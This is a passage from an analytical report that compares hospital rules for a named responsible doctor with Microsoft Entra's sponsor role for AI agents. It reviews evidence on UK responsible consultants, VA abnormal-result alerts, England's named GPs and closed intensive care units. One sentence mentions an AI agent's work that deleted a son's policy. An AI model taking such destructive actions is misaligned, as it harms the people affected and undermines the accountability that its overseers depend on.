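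The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Guidance for Taking Responsibility* (2014) gives the responsible consultant overall responsibility for the management, coordination and continuity of a patient's care throughout the hospital stay, including discharge arrangements. A consultant normally holds this role, but another senior doctor with the right competence can hold it, as can a midwife in maternity care.

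The Academy holds the consultant responsible for a patient's overall care, but not for everything that colleagues do. In its example, a respiratory physician is the responsible consultant for a patient who also needs to see a dermatologist. The dermatologist is accountable for delivering the skin treatment effectively, while the respiratory physician keeps overall responsibility for the patient's care. Nurses, therapists, diagnostic staff and administrators also remain accountable for their own actions.

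To extend the Academy's example, suppose the dermatologist prescribes the wrong dose of a cream. That error is the dermatologist's. If the dermatologist asks for a blood test and nobody reads the result, the respiratory physician is more open to blame, because the Academy expects the responsible consultant to ensure that somebody deals properly with test reports, clinical problems and complaints. The consultant need not interpret every report but must notice when one has not been dealt with. This role is close to that of Thompson's overseer, who is responsible for how the work fits together, except that the consultant also treats the patient.

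An employer or regulator may find that a consultant who ignores the role has behaved unprofessionally. The Academy adds that the scheme will work only if employers support it.

The first is recognised authority within the organisation, which trusts must give the consultant so that a patient's problems are resolved promptly. However, the Academy rules out any change to management structures, and describes the authority as a right to raise issues on the patient's behalf and to expect others to address them. A respiratory physician could use it to press the radiology department about a late scan, but would not be in charge of the radiologists. The Academy does not explain what happens if the radiologists refuse because they have forty other scans to do.

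The second is time. The Academy accepts that the role will sometimes bring extra duties, and says that if these become a significant burden, the employer should allow for them when planning the consultant's workload. Somebody therefore has to notice the burden first and persuade a manager that it is significant. The guidance sets no number of hours and no limit on how many patients one consultant may have, but it does treat time as something the employer owes. Microsoft has no equivalent requirement for sponsors.

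### Changing the name and telling the patient

The Academy wants the same consultant to stay responsible for the whole admission wherever possible, but it allows a change for two main reasons. The first is the consultant's absence, and the acceptable length depends on the patient. A consultant should transfer critical care patients if away for perhaps a day or two, but can be away for longer from a long-stay patient on an ordinary ward. The second is that the patient needs a different team. If someone admitted with pneumonia falls and breaks a hip, the orthopaedic surgeon takes over from the physician, who should keep following the patient's progress and may resume the role later.

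Under the Academy's rule, all parties must agree to a formal transfer of responsibility and document it, before the consultant leaves if the absence is planned. Entra can pass the sponsor role to a manager without the manager's agreement or knowledge, which would not count as a transfer under that rule.

Staff must also tell the patient about any change and update the displayed name at once. Trusts can choose how to display the name, and some already used a board above the bed, a card on the bedside table or the patient's television screen. The name also goes in the notes. Patients need to know how to contact the consultant, who may be off duty or working elsewhere, and when the consultant will next be available in person.

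For quicker answers, the Academy adds a named nurse, who looks after the patient for one shift and is the first point of contact. The nurse must either know the patient's circumstances or know how to find out. A patient with a question at midnight needs someone who is awake, who doesn't have to be the person with overall responsibility. A single-owner scheme can easily confuse these two roles.

Like patients, people affected by an AI agent's work might want to know who is responsible for it. The son whose policy was deleted could find out who was responsible only by asking the broker.

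### Whether the recorded name is right

Even a careful hospital can record the wrong doctor, because responsibility for a patient may change several times. For the patient with pneumonia, the emergency clinician's responsibility should end when the patient leaves the emergency department. A consultant on the admissions unit takes over, then usually a different one on the ward, then the orthopaedic surgeon. If the record isn't updated after each handover, a nurse with an urgent question will call a doctor who is no longer responsible for the patient.

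The Academy wants patients who end up on another specialty's ward, whom it calls outliers, to stay with their original consultant. The risk is that ward staff may instead call the consultant they see there every day. Many hospitals also have a "consultant of the week", and the Academy asks only for flexibility in combining that system with keeping patients under their original consultant.

Compliance checks may miss such errors. ACGME monitors its supervision requirements by questioning programme leaders, surveying residents and faculty, and asking further questions during site visits. A resident can truthfully say that they always know who the attending is, even if the computer lists somebody else. A better test would be to take a random sample of patients, look up the attending recorded for each, and ask that doctor whether the patient is theirs. A company could test its sponsors the same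 way, by calling fifty of them and asking what their agents do.

A hospital could also ask the patients in the sample to name their doctor. If many couldn't, that would suggest that assigning a doctor is not enough to give patients someone to take their concerns to, which was much of the point of the British scheme. It would not show that the records were wrong, because the staff might still know whom to call.

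### One name and a team

The most developed objection comes from Braude, Fertleman and Dhesi (2017), three British consultant physicians, one also a barrister, whose work involves sharing patients with other doctors. They point out that official bodies were asking for two different things. Ministers wanted one name per patient, while professional bodies and national reviews of patient deaths recommended that surgeons, anaesthetists and specialists in the care of older people look after patients jointly. There was growing evidence that joint care worked.

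One account describes three ways for consultants to share care within one hospital. An obstetrician may remain responsible for a patient and regularly consult a haematologist. An orthopaedic surgeon may transfer a patient outright to a specialist in older people's medicine. Existing guidance covers both of these arrangements but is much less helpful for the third, in which two or more named consultants look after the patient together. Under the only guidance the account identifies for that case, each specialist is responsible for their own care and the trust has to provide a safe system.

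Their best example is a patient whom nobody warns about delirium. Delirium is a known risk of heart surgery with a bypass machine and can leave lasting damage. Before the operation, a family doctor, a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a physician may each see the patient and describe different risks. The surgeon completes the consent form, but the anaesthetist or the physician may be better placed to reduce the risk of delirium, so the duty to mention it may belong to one of them. If nobody mentions it, each of the four may have assumed that another would.

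The Academy had anticipated part of this in its guidance. It wrote that the role "does not undermine" teamwork and that many clinical decisions will still arise in the team. It also said that staff should not automatically refer every issue to the responsible consultant, and that other team members should keep giving advice as before.

This is a good answer to the fear that a named consultant will take over all the decisions. It also helps in principle with the delirium case, because a consultant who coordinates the whole stay should ask whether anybody has discussed delirium. But those conversations happen before admission, when the patient may not yet have a responsible consultant, and the Academy's guidance covers only the hospital stay.

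The answer is weaker when two consultants disagree. Braude and colleagues ask who is responsible if a surgeon refuses to follow a physician's recommendation. Under the Academy's definitions, each is accountable for their own part and one has overall responsibility, but this does not include the power to overrule the other. Guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, does not help either. Under the passage Braude and colleagues quote, doctors are accountable to the Council for the decision to refer, but not for what a colleague does after the referral.

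The article proposes local agreements between specialties rather than abolishing the single named doctor. These agreements would settle in advance what expertise each specialty will provide, who covers nights and weekends, and how the teams hand over patients and share complaints. One reason the article gives for keeping the same doctor is that patients prefer continuity, even when a transfer would suit the clinicians better.

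Neither side had much evidence about the effects of naming a single responsible clinician. The bodies behind the Academy's guidance "believe" that it will benefit patients and improve care, but the guidance cites no trial or comparison. Braude and colleagues argue from experience and give no count of patients harmed by confusion over who was in charge.

### The hospital rules beside Entra's

On paper, an Entra sponsor can switch off the agent without asking anybody. A British consultant lacks that power, so the respiratory physician has to persuade the dermatologist. Hospital rules are much stricter than Microsoft's about who can be named and what happens when the name changes. They also state what everyone else still has to do, which makes the named doctor less likely to become the only person who answers for a mistake. The table compares the American rules, some binding and some explanatory,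 with the Academy's guidance and Microsoft's rule for sponsors.

| | American hospital rules | British guidance | Entra sponsor rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | The doctor needs hospital privileges for the care they give | A consultant or another clinician with the right competence | No check |
| Authority | Attendings direct care and decide how much to delegate to residents | A right to raise problems and expect colleagues to address them | Can disable or delete the agent, but not re-enable it or change its settings |
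| Time | Supervisors' assignments must last long enough for them to assess residents | Employers should adjust workloads if the extra duties are significant | No requirement |
| Visibility | Doctors must explain their roles to patients and the team | The name appears near the bed and in the notes, with a way to make contact | Administrators can look up the sponsor |
| Transfer | Training programmes must monitor structured handoffs | All parties agree and document it, and staff tell the patient | The role can pass to the sponsor's manager, who may not know |
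| Others' continuing duties | Every physician shares responsibility, and staff authenticate their own entries | Each clinician stays accountable for their own acts | An optional technical owner manages settings and credentials |

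## Test-result alerts sent to one doctor or two

The British debate over named consultants drew on almost no data. Some data exist on a narrower question, which is whether abnormal scans get more reliable attention when a hospital notifies one clinician or two. Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2009), in *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, followed 1,196 alerts about abnormal images at a hospital in Houston and its five satellite clinics. The hospital is part of Veterans Affairs (VA), the national health system for US military veterans. The alerts came from 123,638 outpatient X-rays and scans between November 2007 and June 2008, so fewer than 1% of images led to an alert.

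### How the alerts reached clinicians

When radiologists saw something that needed action, such as a possible tumour, they added a code to the report, and the software sent an alert to the clinician who had ordered the test. Alerts appeared on screen whenever clinicians logged in or switched between patient records, but they could bypass them. Unopened alerts disappeared from the screen after two weeks.

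Each patient also had a regular primary care clinician. If that clinician ordered the scan, only they received the alert. If a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in ordered it, the software sent a second alert to the regular clinician as a safeguard. The researchers treated both recipients as responsible.

Two weeks after each alert, the researchers checked whether any recipient had opened it. A reviewer who didn't know whether it had been opened then searched the patient's record for a response, such as a call to the patient or an order for another test. If there was none, a second investigator confirmed this and telephoned the clinician, in case they had acted without recording it. An alert lacked timely follow-up if nobody had acted within four weeks. When two clinicians received an alert, action by either was enough.

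Nobody opened 217 of the alerts (18.1%). Clinicians did not follow up 92 alerts (7.7%) in time, including 71 that someone had opened. The share without timely follow-up was 7.3% for opened alerts and 9.7% for unopened ones, a difference that chance could explain. A log showing that the responsible person saw a warning is therefore poor evidence that they acted on it.

Of the 92 results, 62 had raised suspicion of a new cancer. Within nine months of the tests, 26 had led to a new diagnosis, 11 of them cancer. Two patients had died of causes related to the condition on the image, though the study can't show whether faster follow-up would have saved them. The researchers urged clinicians to act when they telephoned, so the study also can't show how long the results would otherwise have waited. A week after the calls, clinicians had taken the appropriate action in half of the cases.

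### The size of the difference

Alerts sent to two clinicians had higher odds of missed follow-up than alerts sent to one (odds ratio 1.99, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 3.48). The odds are the number of missed alerts divided by the number handled. If clinicians missed 7% of alerts sent to one person, for example, an odds ratio of 1.99 would mean they missed about 13% of alerts sent to two. The ends of the confidence interval would give 7.4% and 21%, so the true difference could be negligible or very large.

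Clinicians in Houston actually missed 39 of 589 single alerts (6.6%) and 53 of 607 dual alerts (8.7%). Those counts give an odds ratio of only about 1.35, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The 13% figure comes from a statistical model that also takes into account who ordered the test, the type of scan, whether the radiologist telephoned and whether the patient was admitted to hospital.

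The adjustment probably raised the odds ratio because dual alerts more often involved patients who were getting prompt care anyway. For example, clinicians missed 3.0% of alerts for tests ordered in emergency medicine, compared with 9.5% in primary care. But the routing rule tied the number of recipients closely to who had ordered the test, so the model can't fully separate the effects of the two.

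Even before adjustment, dual alerts were a disappointing safeguard. In Houston, both clinicians failed to act on about one dual alert in eleven. If each had missed 7% of alerts independently, both would have missed the same one about once in 200 times.

### Did sharing cause the lapses?

Singh and colleagues suggest that when two clinicians received an alert, each may have assumed the other was dealing with the result, which would be diffusion of responsibility. Seven of the clinicians they telephoned volunteered that somebody else was responsible. This supports the explanation but does not establish it, because the researchers did not ask everyone and do not report how many of the seven had received dual alerts.

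Absence could explain some of the lapses instead. Trainees spent only half a day to one day in the outpatient clinics every two weeks, and 49% of the alerts on tests they had ordered went unopened. The software sent a second alert because the person who ordered the test was not the patient's regular clinician. A single alert went to someone who had chosen the test and would probably see the patient again. With a dual alert, the person who knew why the test had been done was not the one who knew the patient.

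The hospital's tracking may also have missed some results that no one had acted on. *Communication Outcomes of Critical Imaging Results in a Computerized Notification System* (Singh, Arora and colleagues, 2007) describes how the radiology department reported unopened alerts to the heads of the clinical services. The hospital counted a dual alert as resolved once either recipient had opened it. If a stand-in opened an alert and did nothing, the department would therefore not report it to the service head.

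That earlier study, which covered alerts sent between March and May 2006, found that fewer results were lost when two clinicians had received the alert, which is a reason to doubt the later finding. It examined only alerts that nobody had opened. It counted a result as lost if the clinician was still unaware of it about four weeks later or if the researchers could not reach anyone.

| Outcome in Houston | One clinician alerted | Two clinicians alerted |
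|---|---|---|
| Result lost, among unopened alerts, 2006 | 28 of 187 (15.0%) | 17 of 181 (9.4%) |
| Alert unopened after two weeks, 2007–08 | 71 of 589 (12.0%) | 146 of 607 (24.0%) |
| No timely follow-up, 2007–08 | 39 of 589 (6.6%) | 53 of 607 (8.7%) |

The 2006 difference could also be due to chance, and the study was too small to tell. But in 52 of the study's cases, the backup clinician was the first to document a response. Some of those patients might have waited much longer without the second alert.

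Later VA research doesn't resolve the conflict. *Notification of Abnormal Lab Test Results In An Electronic Medical Record* (Singh and Thomas, 2010) reports that 6.8% of 1,163 laboratory alerts lacked timely follow-up, close to the rate for scans. Its abstract links missed results to new rather than known diagnoses and does not mention dual alerts. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* (Powell, Sittig and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 88 VA investigations of delayed diagnoses and found unclear responsibility in 11. In one, a primary care clinician and a specialist both received a biopsy result and neither took appropriate action. This case fits the diffusion explanation, but it doesn't provide a failure rate for dual alerts, because the review contains no cases in which two recipients caught a result that one would have missed.

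The evidence therefore doesn't support simply removing the second recipient. The Houston researchers never observed what happens when a specialist or a trainee is the only person to receive an alert. A hospital could find out more by sending all such alerts to both clinicians and stating in a random half of them which clinician must act.

### The radiologist's telephone call

A call from the radiologist in addition to the alert was associated with much lower odds of missed follow-up (odds ratio 0.12). Among patients not later admitted to hospital, clinicians missed follow-up on 3 of 206 results that came with a call (1.5%) and 84 of 745 that came as an alert alone (11.3%).

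Differences in urgency probably explain much of this gap. Hospital policy required a call only for findings that were life-threatening or needed emergency treatment, which excluded a shadow on a lung that might be cancer. A clinician is unlikely to set aside a finding urgent enough to require a call, however it arrives.

Calls do seem to prompt some action on less urgent results. AHRQ PSNet (2016), a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, summarises a study in which researchers sent primary care clinicians a secure email about an abnormal result that still needed follow-up, then telephoned a week later if there had been none. About 11% of clinicians acted after the email, and far more did after the calls. However, the callers were researchers pursuing a known lapse, and a routine call might be less effective.

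The usual objection to telephoning results is the workload. An interviewee in Wright, Lennox and colleagues (2020), *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures*, estimated that telephoning every abnormal radiology result could mean calls for up to 80% of tests. Houston sent alerts for a much smaller share of results. The 1,196 alerts in the study come to about five a day across the hospital and its clinics. A radiology department might manage that many calls, although radiologists elsewhere had complained of long waits on the line.

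### When the only recipient cannot act

Another study at the Houston hospital shows how badly sending alerts to a single recipient can work. *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records* (Singh, Wilson and colleagues, 2009) investigated why so many positive stool tests, which can be an early sign of bowel cancer, got no response. Patients took a test card home, and many never returned it, so the laboratory entered the order only when a card came back. Unless someone had written the clinician's name on the card, the technician could not easily tell who had asked for the test. The laboratory dealt with this by entering one of its own staff as the ordering clinician.

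The software was supposed to copy the alert to the patient's primary care clinician, but somebody had set it up wrongly and the copy never went out. The laboratory employee did not know they were the only recipient. Of 117 such alerts, 29.9% had no follow-up within 30 days, compared with 4.5% of the alerts that named a clinician.

In November 2008, the hospital corrected the setting so that the primary care clinician received these alerts too. The share without follow-up immediately fell to 5.4% and stayed low for the four months the researchers tracked. The rate for the other alerts hardly changed, so a general improvement at the hospital is unlikely to explain the drop. Adding a second recipient helped a great deal here because the first could not treat the patient. An employee who becomes an AI agent's sponsor merely by creating it could be similarly unable to act on a warning about a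 department they don't work in.

Alerts can also go to a clinician who is away or has left. Inadequate cover for absent staff contributed to 18 of the 88 delays that Powell and colleagues reviewed. Biopsy results went to a clinician on maternity leave, and nobody else received them. Imaging results went to a resident who had finished the rotation and left. The 2006 alerts in Houston included five sent to clinicians who had recently left or were away for an extended period, even though the hospital had taught staff to appoint a substitute in the software.

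Overload contributed to 20 of the 88 delays. One clinician was receiving more than 100 notifications a day. Another, covering for a colleague, received more than 200 in one day and missed an abnormal result. Both were correctly listed and at work. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Information overload and missed test results in electronic health record–based settings* (2014), most VA primary care doctors in a national survey said they received more alerts than they could manage effectively, with a mean of 63 a day. *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* reports on focus groups at two VA facilities, where clinicians said many of their alerts had nothing to do with abnormal results and seemed unnecessary.

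The counts of 20, 18 and 11 overlap and come from incidents that staff chose to report, so they do not show that overload is a more common cause than unclear responsibility. But they do reveal a drawback of dual alerts that the Houston comparison leaves out, which is that every backup alert adds to the inbox of someone who may be the sole recipient of the next alert. Powell and colleagues advise against safety schemes that depend on sending more notifications to clinicians who already have too many. The problem of how much work one supervisor can safely take on extends beyond alerts.

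### Assigning the next step

Clinicians often disagree about who should deal with a result. In *Primary Care Practitioner Perceptions on the Follow-up of Abnormal Cancer Screening*, a survey of 275 primary care practitioners, 71% thought the clinician who interprets a mammogram should tell the patient about an abnormal result, but only 8% thought so for a lung scan. A specialist and a family doctor could each reasonably expect the other to tell the patient, and neither would do it.

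Singh and colleagues recommended that every institution publish a rule on whether the ordering clinician or the primary care clinician must act on an alert. They also wanted alerts to stay on the screen until a clinician signed a statement of what they had done. In 2015, the VA made the practitioner who orders a laboratory test, or someone they designate, responsible for telling the patient the result. *Adherence to National Guidelines for Timeliness of Test Results Communication to Patients* (Meyer, Scott and Singh, 2022) gives the time limits as seven days if the result requires action and fourteen if it does not.

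Clinicians can still fail to do their part when the rule is clear. *Delay in Diagnosis and Subsequent Suicide at a VISN 15 Medical Facility* (2019), a report by the VA's inspector general, found that clinicians had not consistently acted on the alerts and messages they received, or passed crucial information to colleagues. The inspectors could not fully establish which alerts had arrived, because the notifications from that period no longer existed. Without them, it is hard to tell whether a clinician ignored a warning or never got it. GitHub keeps its review log for only 180 days, so someone investigating a coding agent could face the same difficulty.

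IISE's *Closing the Loop*, a project description from a professional body for industrial engineers, reports on changes at a VA hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. Before the project, the hospital had 578,000 open alerts, no consistent way to escalate them and substitutes who had not been trained for the job. The hospital notified patients of results as the policy required in 76% of cases. Staff updated the policy, trained the substitutes, improved their checks of contact details and introduced a system for tracking notifications. By late 2024, compliance had reached 94% and open alerts had fallen to 158,000. Because the hospital made these changes together and had no comparison site, the contribution of the clearer policy is unknown. The compliance figure also measures only whether patients were told their results, not whether clinicians acted on them. In Houston, clinicians had read most of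 the results they failed to act on.

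## England's named family doctors and closed intensive care units

The Houston studies compared sending an alert to one recipient with sending it to two. England offers a more direct test of naming. In April 2014, a change to the national contract required every general practice to give each patient aged 75 or over a named accountable general practitioner (GP), or family doctor. The requirement did not cover slightly younger patients, so the two groups can be compared. Two research teams looked for a benefit and found none. Some intensive care units go much further and have a specialist take over the patient's care and decide on treatment. Patients often do better in those units, though researchers disagree about why.

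### What the contract changed

The named GP had substantial duties under the contract, which *Effect of Named, Accountable GPs on Continuity of Care* (Lloyd and Steventon, 2016) describes. The GP had to provide continuity of care, which means that a patient mostly sees the same doctor. The GP also had to coordinate the patient's health and social care, ensure that the patient received all appropriate services, and work with staff outside the practice. The government hoped this would keep older people healthy and out of hospital. According to the GP magazine Pulse, Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary, introduced the policy to "restore the personal link" between patients and GPs.

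Practices had until the end of June 2014 to tell patients, by letter or at a consultation, who their named GP was, and had to record that they had done so. If a patient asked for a particular GP, the practice had to make a reasonable effort to agree. But the contract contained no advice to ask patients whom they preferred, and patients could still see any other GP in the practice.

Many patients already had an assigned GP before 2014. Until 2004, people in the UK registered with an individual GP, and most practices' computers still listed one for each patient. Tammes, Payne and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of a named GP scheme on continuity of care*, point out that patients may not have known about this listing and that it may have had little effect on their care. They think the main change in 2014 was that practices told patients their GP's name.

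Suppose a woman of 80 receives a letter naming Dr Khan, who works on Mondays and Thursdays, as her family doctor. She calls on a Tuesday because she is short of breath, and the receptionist books her with whoever is free. The practice has complied with the contract, but Dr Khan, who is accountable for coordinating her care, has not seen her and may not know that she called.

The scheme did not guarantee appointments with the named GP, whose availability still depended on workload, opening hours and part-time contracts. Wise (2016), in *Having a named accountable GP does not improve continuity of care*, reports that practices' core funding rose from £66 to £74 per patient per year when the requirement came in, but this was general income paid as part of a wider reform and was not tied to hours for named GPs. Neither research team describes named GPs gaining any new power over colleagues, hospitals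 or social services. Dr Khan, like every other GP in the practice, could already examine patients, prescribe drugs and refer people to specialists.

### Patients on either side of 75

Every practice in England had to start the scheme at the same time, which left no practices without it for comparison. Barker, Lloyd and Steventon (2016), in *Effect of a national requirement to introduce named accountable general practitioners*, used the age limit instead. Patients became entitled to a named GP at 75, and health does not usually change suddenly at that age, so a jump in continuity of care at 75 would probably be due to the policy.

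The team had records for 255,469 patients aged 65 to 85 at 200 practices. They left out everyone who turned 75 that year, because the database gave only the year of birth and they could not tell who had already become eligible. They then estimated the trend with age separately for the younger and older patients, extended both trends to age 75, and measured the jump as the gap between them at that age.

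The share of patients with a named GP rose from 3.5% to 79.8% at the cut-off. Because the rise was about 76 percentage points instead of 100, the method divides any jump in the outcome by 0.76. For example, a jump of 0.03 in continuity would mean that having a named GP raised continuity by about 0.04 among patients whose assignment depended on their age.

Barker and colleagues measured continuity as the share of a patient's GP contacts that were with the doctor they saw most. A patient who has five contacts, three of them with the same GP, scores 0.6. Over nine months, the estimated effect of a named GP on this score was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.02). Having a named GP also made little difference to how many GP contacts and specialist referrals patients had. Cholesterol tests dropped slightly at age 75, but a further check indicated that the drop predated the policy.

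The confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out all but a very small improvement in continuity during those months. Nine months may be too short, though. The Health Foundation, the charity where the researchers worked, acknowledged that patients might need longer to learn of their entitlement and start asking for their own GP, and the Department of Health made much the same objection. The researchers had also planned to exclude patients in a separate programme for people at high risk of hospital admission, since these patients got a named GP at any age. If they did, the result is little evidence about the frailest patients, who may have most to gain from a doctor who coordinates their care.

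### Two years before and after

Tammes and colleagues followed patients for longer, comparing the two years before April 2014 with the two years after. They took a random sample of 27,500 people from 139 English practices, all aged 65 to 84 in 2012. They grouped patients into those who were 75 or over throughout and those who were under 75 throughout, and excluded anyone who turned 75 during the study.

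Practices were slow to tell patients who their named doctor was, but they eventually told nearly all of them. They had informed 65% of eligible patients by the start of July 2014 and 97% by April 2016. Unsent letters therefore can't explain a later failure to improve continuity.

The continuity index runs from 0, for a patient who never sees the same GP twice, to 1, for a patient who always sees the same one. The average fell from 0.434 to 0.403 among the older patients and from 0.422 to 0.397 among the younger ones. After adjustment for factors such as chronic illness and the number of consultations, the two groups' changes differed by −0.005 (95% confidence interval −0.014 to 0.005), so having a named GP did not noticeably slow the decline.

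The comparison became weaker in its second year because the government extended named GPs to patients of all ages from April 2015. The GP largely had an oversight role for patients under 75, whereas older patients were supposed to receive active, personal care. The researchers also could not see which GP a practice had assigned to each patient, so they could not check whether patients saw that doctor more often. A patient who switched from one regular GP to a newly named one might have benefited as the policy intended without any rise in the index.

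Both studies measured visits, but the contract also asked GPs to coordinate care. If a named GP chased a lost referral without seeing the patient, neither study would have recorded it. Tammes and colleagues acknowledge they do not know whether the GPs felt more accountable for their patients or did anything differently.

Evidence from Sweden is slightly more favourable. *Enabling patient–physician continuity in Swedish primary care* compared people with and without a named GP over the four years after a chronic condition was first recorded. On average, those with a named GP had 48.4% of their visits with the doctor they saw most, compared with 45.7% for those without. These averages are unadjusted, so the difference may not be due to naming a GP. Clinics that name GPs may also have steadier staff, or patients may ask for a named GP because they already have a doctor they like.

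Pereira Gray, Sidaway-Lee and colleagues wrote in a 2019 letter about the English results, *Having a named doctor in general practice is not enough*, that without further measures, naming is "an administrative process only". Barker and colleagues likewise suggested that such schemes might work better if practices had support to change how they organise their work. The Health Foundation mentions changing what receptionists do, or splitting large practices into small teams whose doctors cover for each other. In the example of the 80-year-old woman, a receptionist's offer of a call from Dr Khan's team would have done more for continuity than the letter she received.

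### The rise in emergency admissions

One result from Tammes and colleagues seems to suggest that the policy did harm. The share of older patients with at least one emergency hospital admission rose from 19.9% in the first two years to 26.2% in the second two. Among the younger patients, the study's figures imply a rise from about 11.6% to 13.6%. After adjustment, the increase in the odds of admission was 1.19 times as large among the older patients (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.33), a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

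Ageing is a more likely explanation. Everybody in the study was two years older in the second period, and two more years usually add more risk at 80 than at 68. The statistical model adjusted for patients' age group and chronic conditions, but this would not fully capture growing frailty. Blaming the policy requires assuming that, without it, the odds of admission would have risen at the same rate in both groups. The researchers could have tested that assumption against earlier years, but they report only one period before the policy.

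The choice of sample probably made the rise look steeper than it was. The sample included only patients who were alive in 2016, so nobody in the first period was within two years of death, when emergency admissions are common. Some patients in the second period were that close to death, and they were more likely to be in the older group.

The policy was also supposed to reduce admissions mainly by improving continuity, but continuity fell by about the same amount in both groups, so Tammes and colleagues don't think the fall explains the extra admissions. They could not rule out that the scheme raised admissions in some other way, for example by making GPs take more interest in patients and send them to hospital sooner. Even then, the extra admissions would not necessarily be harmful, since some emergency admissions save lives. The safest reading is that the study found no sign of the promised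 reduction.

### Intensive care units that transfer control

An intensivist is a doctor specially trained to care for critically ill patients. In *Mortality rate and other clinical features observed in Open vs closed format*, Yang, Du and Shao (2019) define a closed intensive care unit as one where an intensivist has full responsibility for patients. In an open unit, another attending doctor remains in charge and intensivists are available only to advise.

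The difference matters most when doctors disagree. Suppose a surgeon's patient is on a ventilator after an operation, and an intensivist thinks the patient is ready to start breathing without it. In an open unit, the surgeon can refuse the intensivist's recommendation, but in a closed unit the intensivist decides. The British responsible consultant, who can raise a problem with colleagues but not overrule them, is more like the intensivist in an open unit.

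*Physician staffing patterns and clinical outcomes in critically ill patients* (Pronovost, Angus and colleagues, 2002) reviewed 26 observational studies of how intensive care units use intensivists. It classed staffing as "high-intensity" if the unit was closed or an intensivist had to be consulted about every patient, and "low-intensity" if the unit had no intensivist or consultation was optional. Hospital mortality was lower with high-intensity staffing in 16 of 17 studies, with a pooled relative risk of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.82). At that ratio, if 20 of every 100 patients died in low-intensity units, about 14 of every 100 would die in high-intensity ones. The relative risk of death within the unit was 0.61.

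This effect is large, but it reflects more than the intensivist's authority. The high-intensity group includes units where the intensivist only advises, and the low-intensity group includes units with no intensivist at all. A patient who moves from a unit with no intensivist to a closed one gains a specialist as well as a doctor with more control. None of the studies assigned patients or units at random.

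Seattle-area research has the same problem. HealthDay's *Type of ICU Influences Lung Injury Survival* (2007) reports that among 1,075 patients with acute lung injury, those in closed units were about a third less likely to die. But the underlying study, *Effect of intensive care unit organizational model and structure on outcomes* (2007), also counted a unit as closed if an intensivist had to manage patients jointly with another doctor. A related analysis, *The effect of an intensive care unit staffing model on tidal volume*, found that closed units set ventilators to deliver smaller breaths, which are gentler on injured lungs, but that this did not explain their lower mortality.

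### Levy's contrary result

Levy, Rapoport and colleagues (2008), in *Association between critical care physician management and patient mortality*, came to the opposite conclusion with far more patients. Using records of 101,832 people treated in 123 American units between 2000 and 2004, they compared patients managed by intensivists for their whole stay with patients managed by other doctors. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, those managed by intensivists were more likely to die.

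McFeely (2008), in *Does Intensivist Management Improve Patient Outcomes in The ICU?*, reports that in units where intensivists managed at least 95% of patients, the patients they managed died 9% more often than their severity scores predicted. In units where intensivists managed 5% or fewer, the patients they did not manage died 9% less often than predicted.

The intensivists in this study had overall responsibility for their patients, according to NEJM Clinician, so a lack of formal authority can't explain the result, but patient selection might. In most of the units, the admitting doctor chose whether to involve an intensivist, and would have had more reason to do so for a patient who was getting worse. A severity score cannot record everything that worried the doctor. Marik, Myburgh and colleagues (2008) argued in *What Conclusions Should Be Drawn between Critical Care Physician Management*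 that no one could answer the question from the database, since sicker patients went to larger academic hospitals with intensivists and died there because they were sicker.

In an interview for Today's Hospitalist's *Controversy in the ICU* (2008), Levy described a separate comparison between hospitals where intensivists managed every patient and hospitals where they managed, at most, some patients for part of their stay. Admitting doctors in both groups had no choice about whether to refer a patient to an intensivist. The risk of death was 47% higher where intensivists managed every patient. Differences between the hospitals' patients could still explain this, but individual doctors' decisions about whom to refer could not.

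Levy also suggested ways intensivists might do harm. They performed more procedures, each of which can cause complications, and they may have relied on their own judgment where a standard protocol would have served patients better. Handoffs between doctors may also have led to miscommunication. Levy would still want an intensivist for a relative. Another weakness of the database was that it did not separate hospital-based intensivists from critical care doctors who also saw patients in an office. McFeely adds that some units may have had a specialist with full authority but little time to use it, who visited once a day and then left the patient to others.

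### Later reviews

Wilcox, Chong and colleagues (2013), in *Do Intensivist Staffing Patterns Influence Hospital Mortality Following ICU Admission?*, combined 52 studies and found a smaller benefit than the 2002 review. The relative risk of death in hospital with high-intensity staffing was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The pooled figures did not adjust for how ill the patients were. The benefit was clearest in units that mixed medical and surgical patients, with a relative risk of 0.76, and did not appear in purely medical units, where the estimate was 1.1. For studies from 2010 to 2012, the estimate was 1.2, with an interval that included a benefit.

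The benefit may have shrunk because units without intensivists adopted the same protocols. McFeely suggested this explanation for the American units that did well without specialists. If so, some of what intensivists once contributed was knowledge that others could copy.

Oh and Song (2023), in *Trained intensivist coverage and survival outcomes in critically ill patients*, cite a more recent meta-analysis of 90 studies and 444,042 patients that found no difference in overall mortality between closed and open units. Their own study of 1,147,493 patients in South Korea found lower odds of death in hospitals that employed trained intensivists (odds ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.81). They describe this as a benefit of closed units, but they classified patients by whether the hospital employed intensivists, not by who made the decisions. Patients in the intensivist group were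 also more often in top-tier general hospitals (68%, compared with 22% of the others), and their stays cost more ($11,130 on average, compared with $6,766). The study adjusted for hospital type, but it can hardly separate the effect of intensivists' authority from the effects of money, equipment and nursing.

### The same specialists, with and without control

The most useful study for separating the effect of authority from that of expertise is *Impact of staffing model conversion from a mandatory critical care consultation model* (Ko, Cho and colleagues, 2021), which compared two periods in one medical intensive care unit at Seoul National University Hospital. Until August 2017, two intensivists saw every patient daily and advised on treatment, but the original attending stayed in charge. From September 2017, the hospital formally transferred each patient to an intensivist. The same two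 intensivists worked there throughout, so a gain in specialist knowledge is unlikely to explain any improvement.

Deaths in the unit fell from 35.2% of 987 patients to 31.2% of 539, a difference that could be due to chance. But the later patients had worse severity scores on arrival, and after adjustment for this and other factors, their odds of death were 35% lower (odds ratio 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.83). The share of patients who developed pneumonia from a ventilator fell from 8.6% to 3.5%. Doctors also put fewer lines into large veins, a procedure that can cause infection. These changes fit the idea that an intensivist in charge can leave out a risky procedure, while an adviser could only suggest leaving it out.

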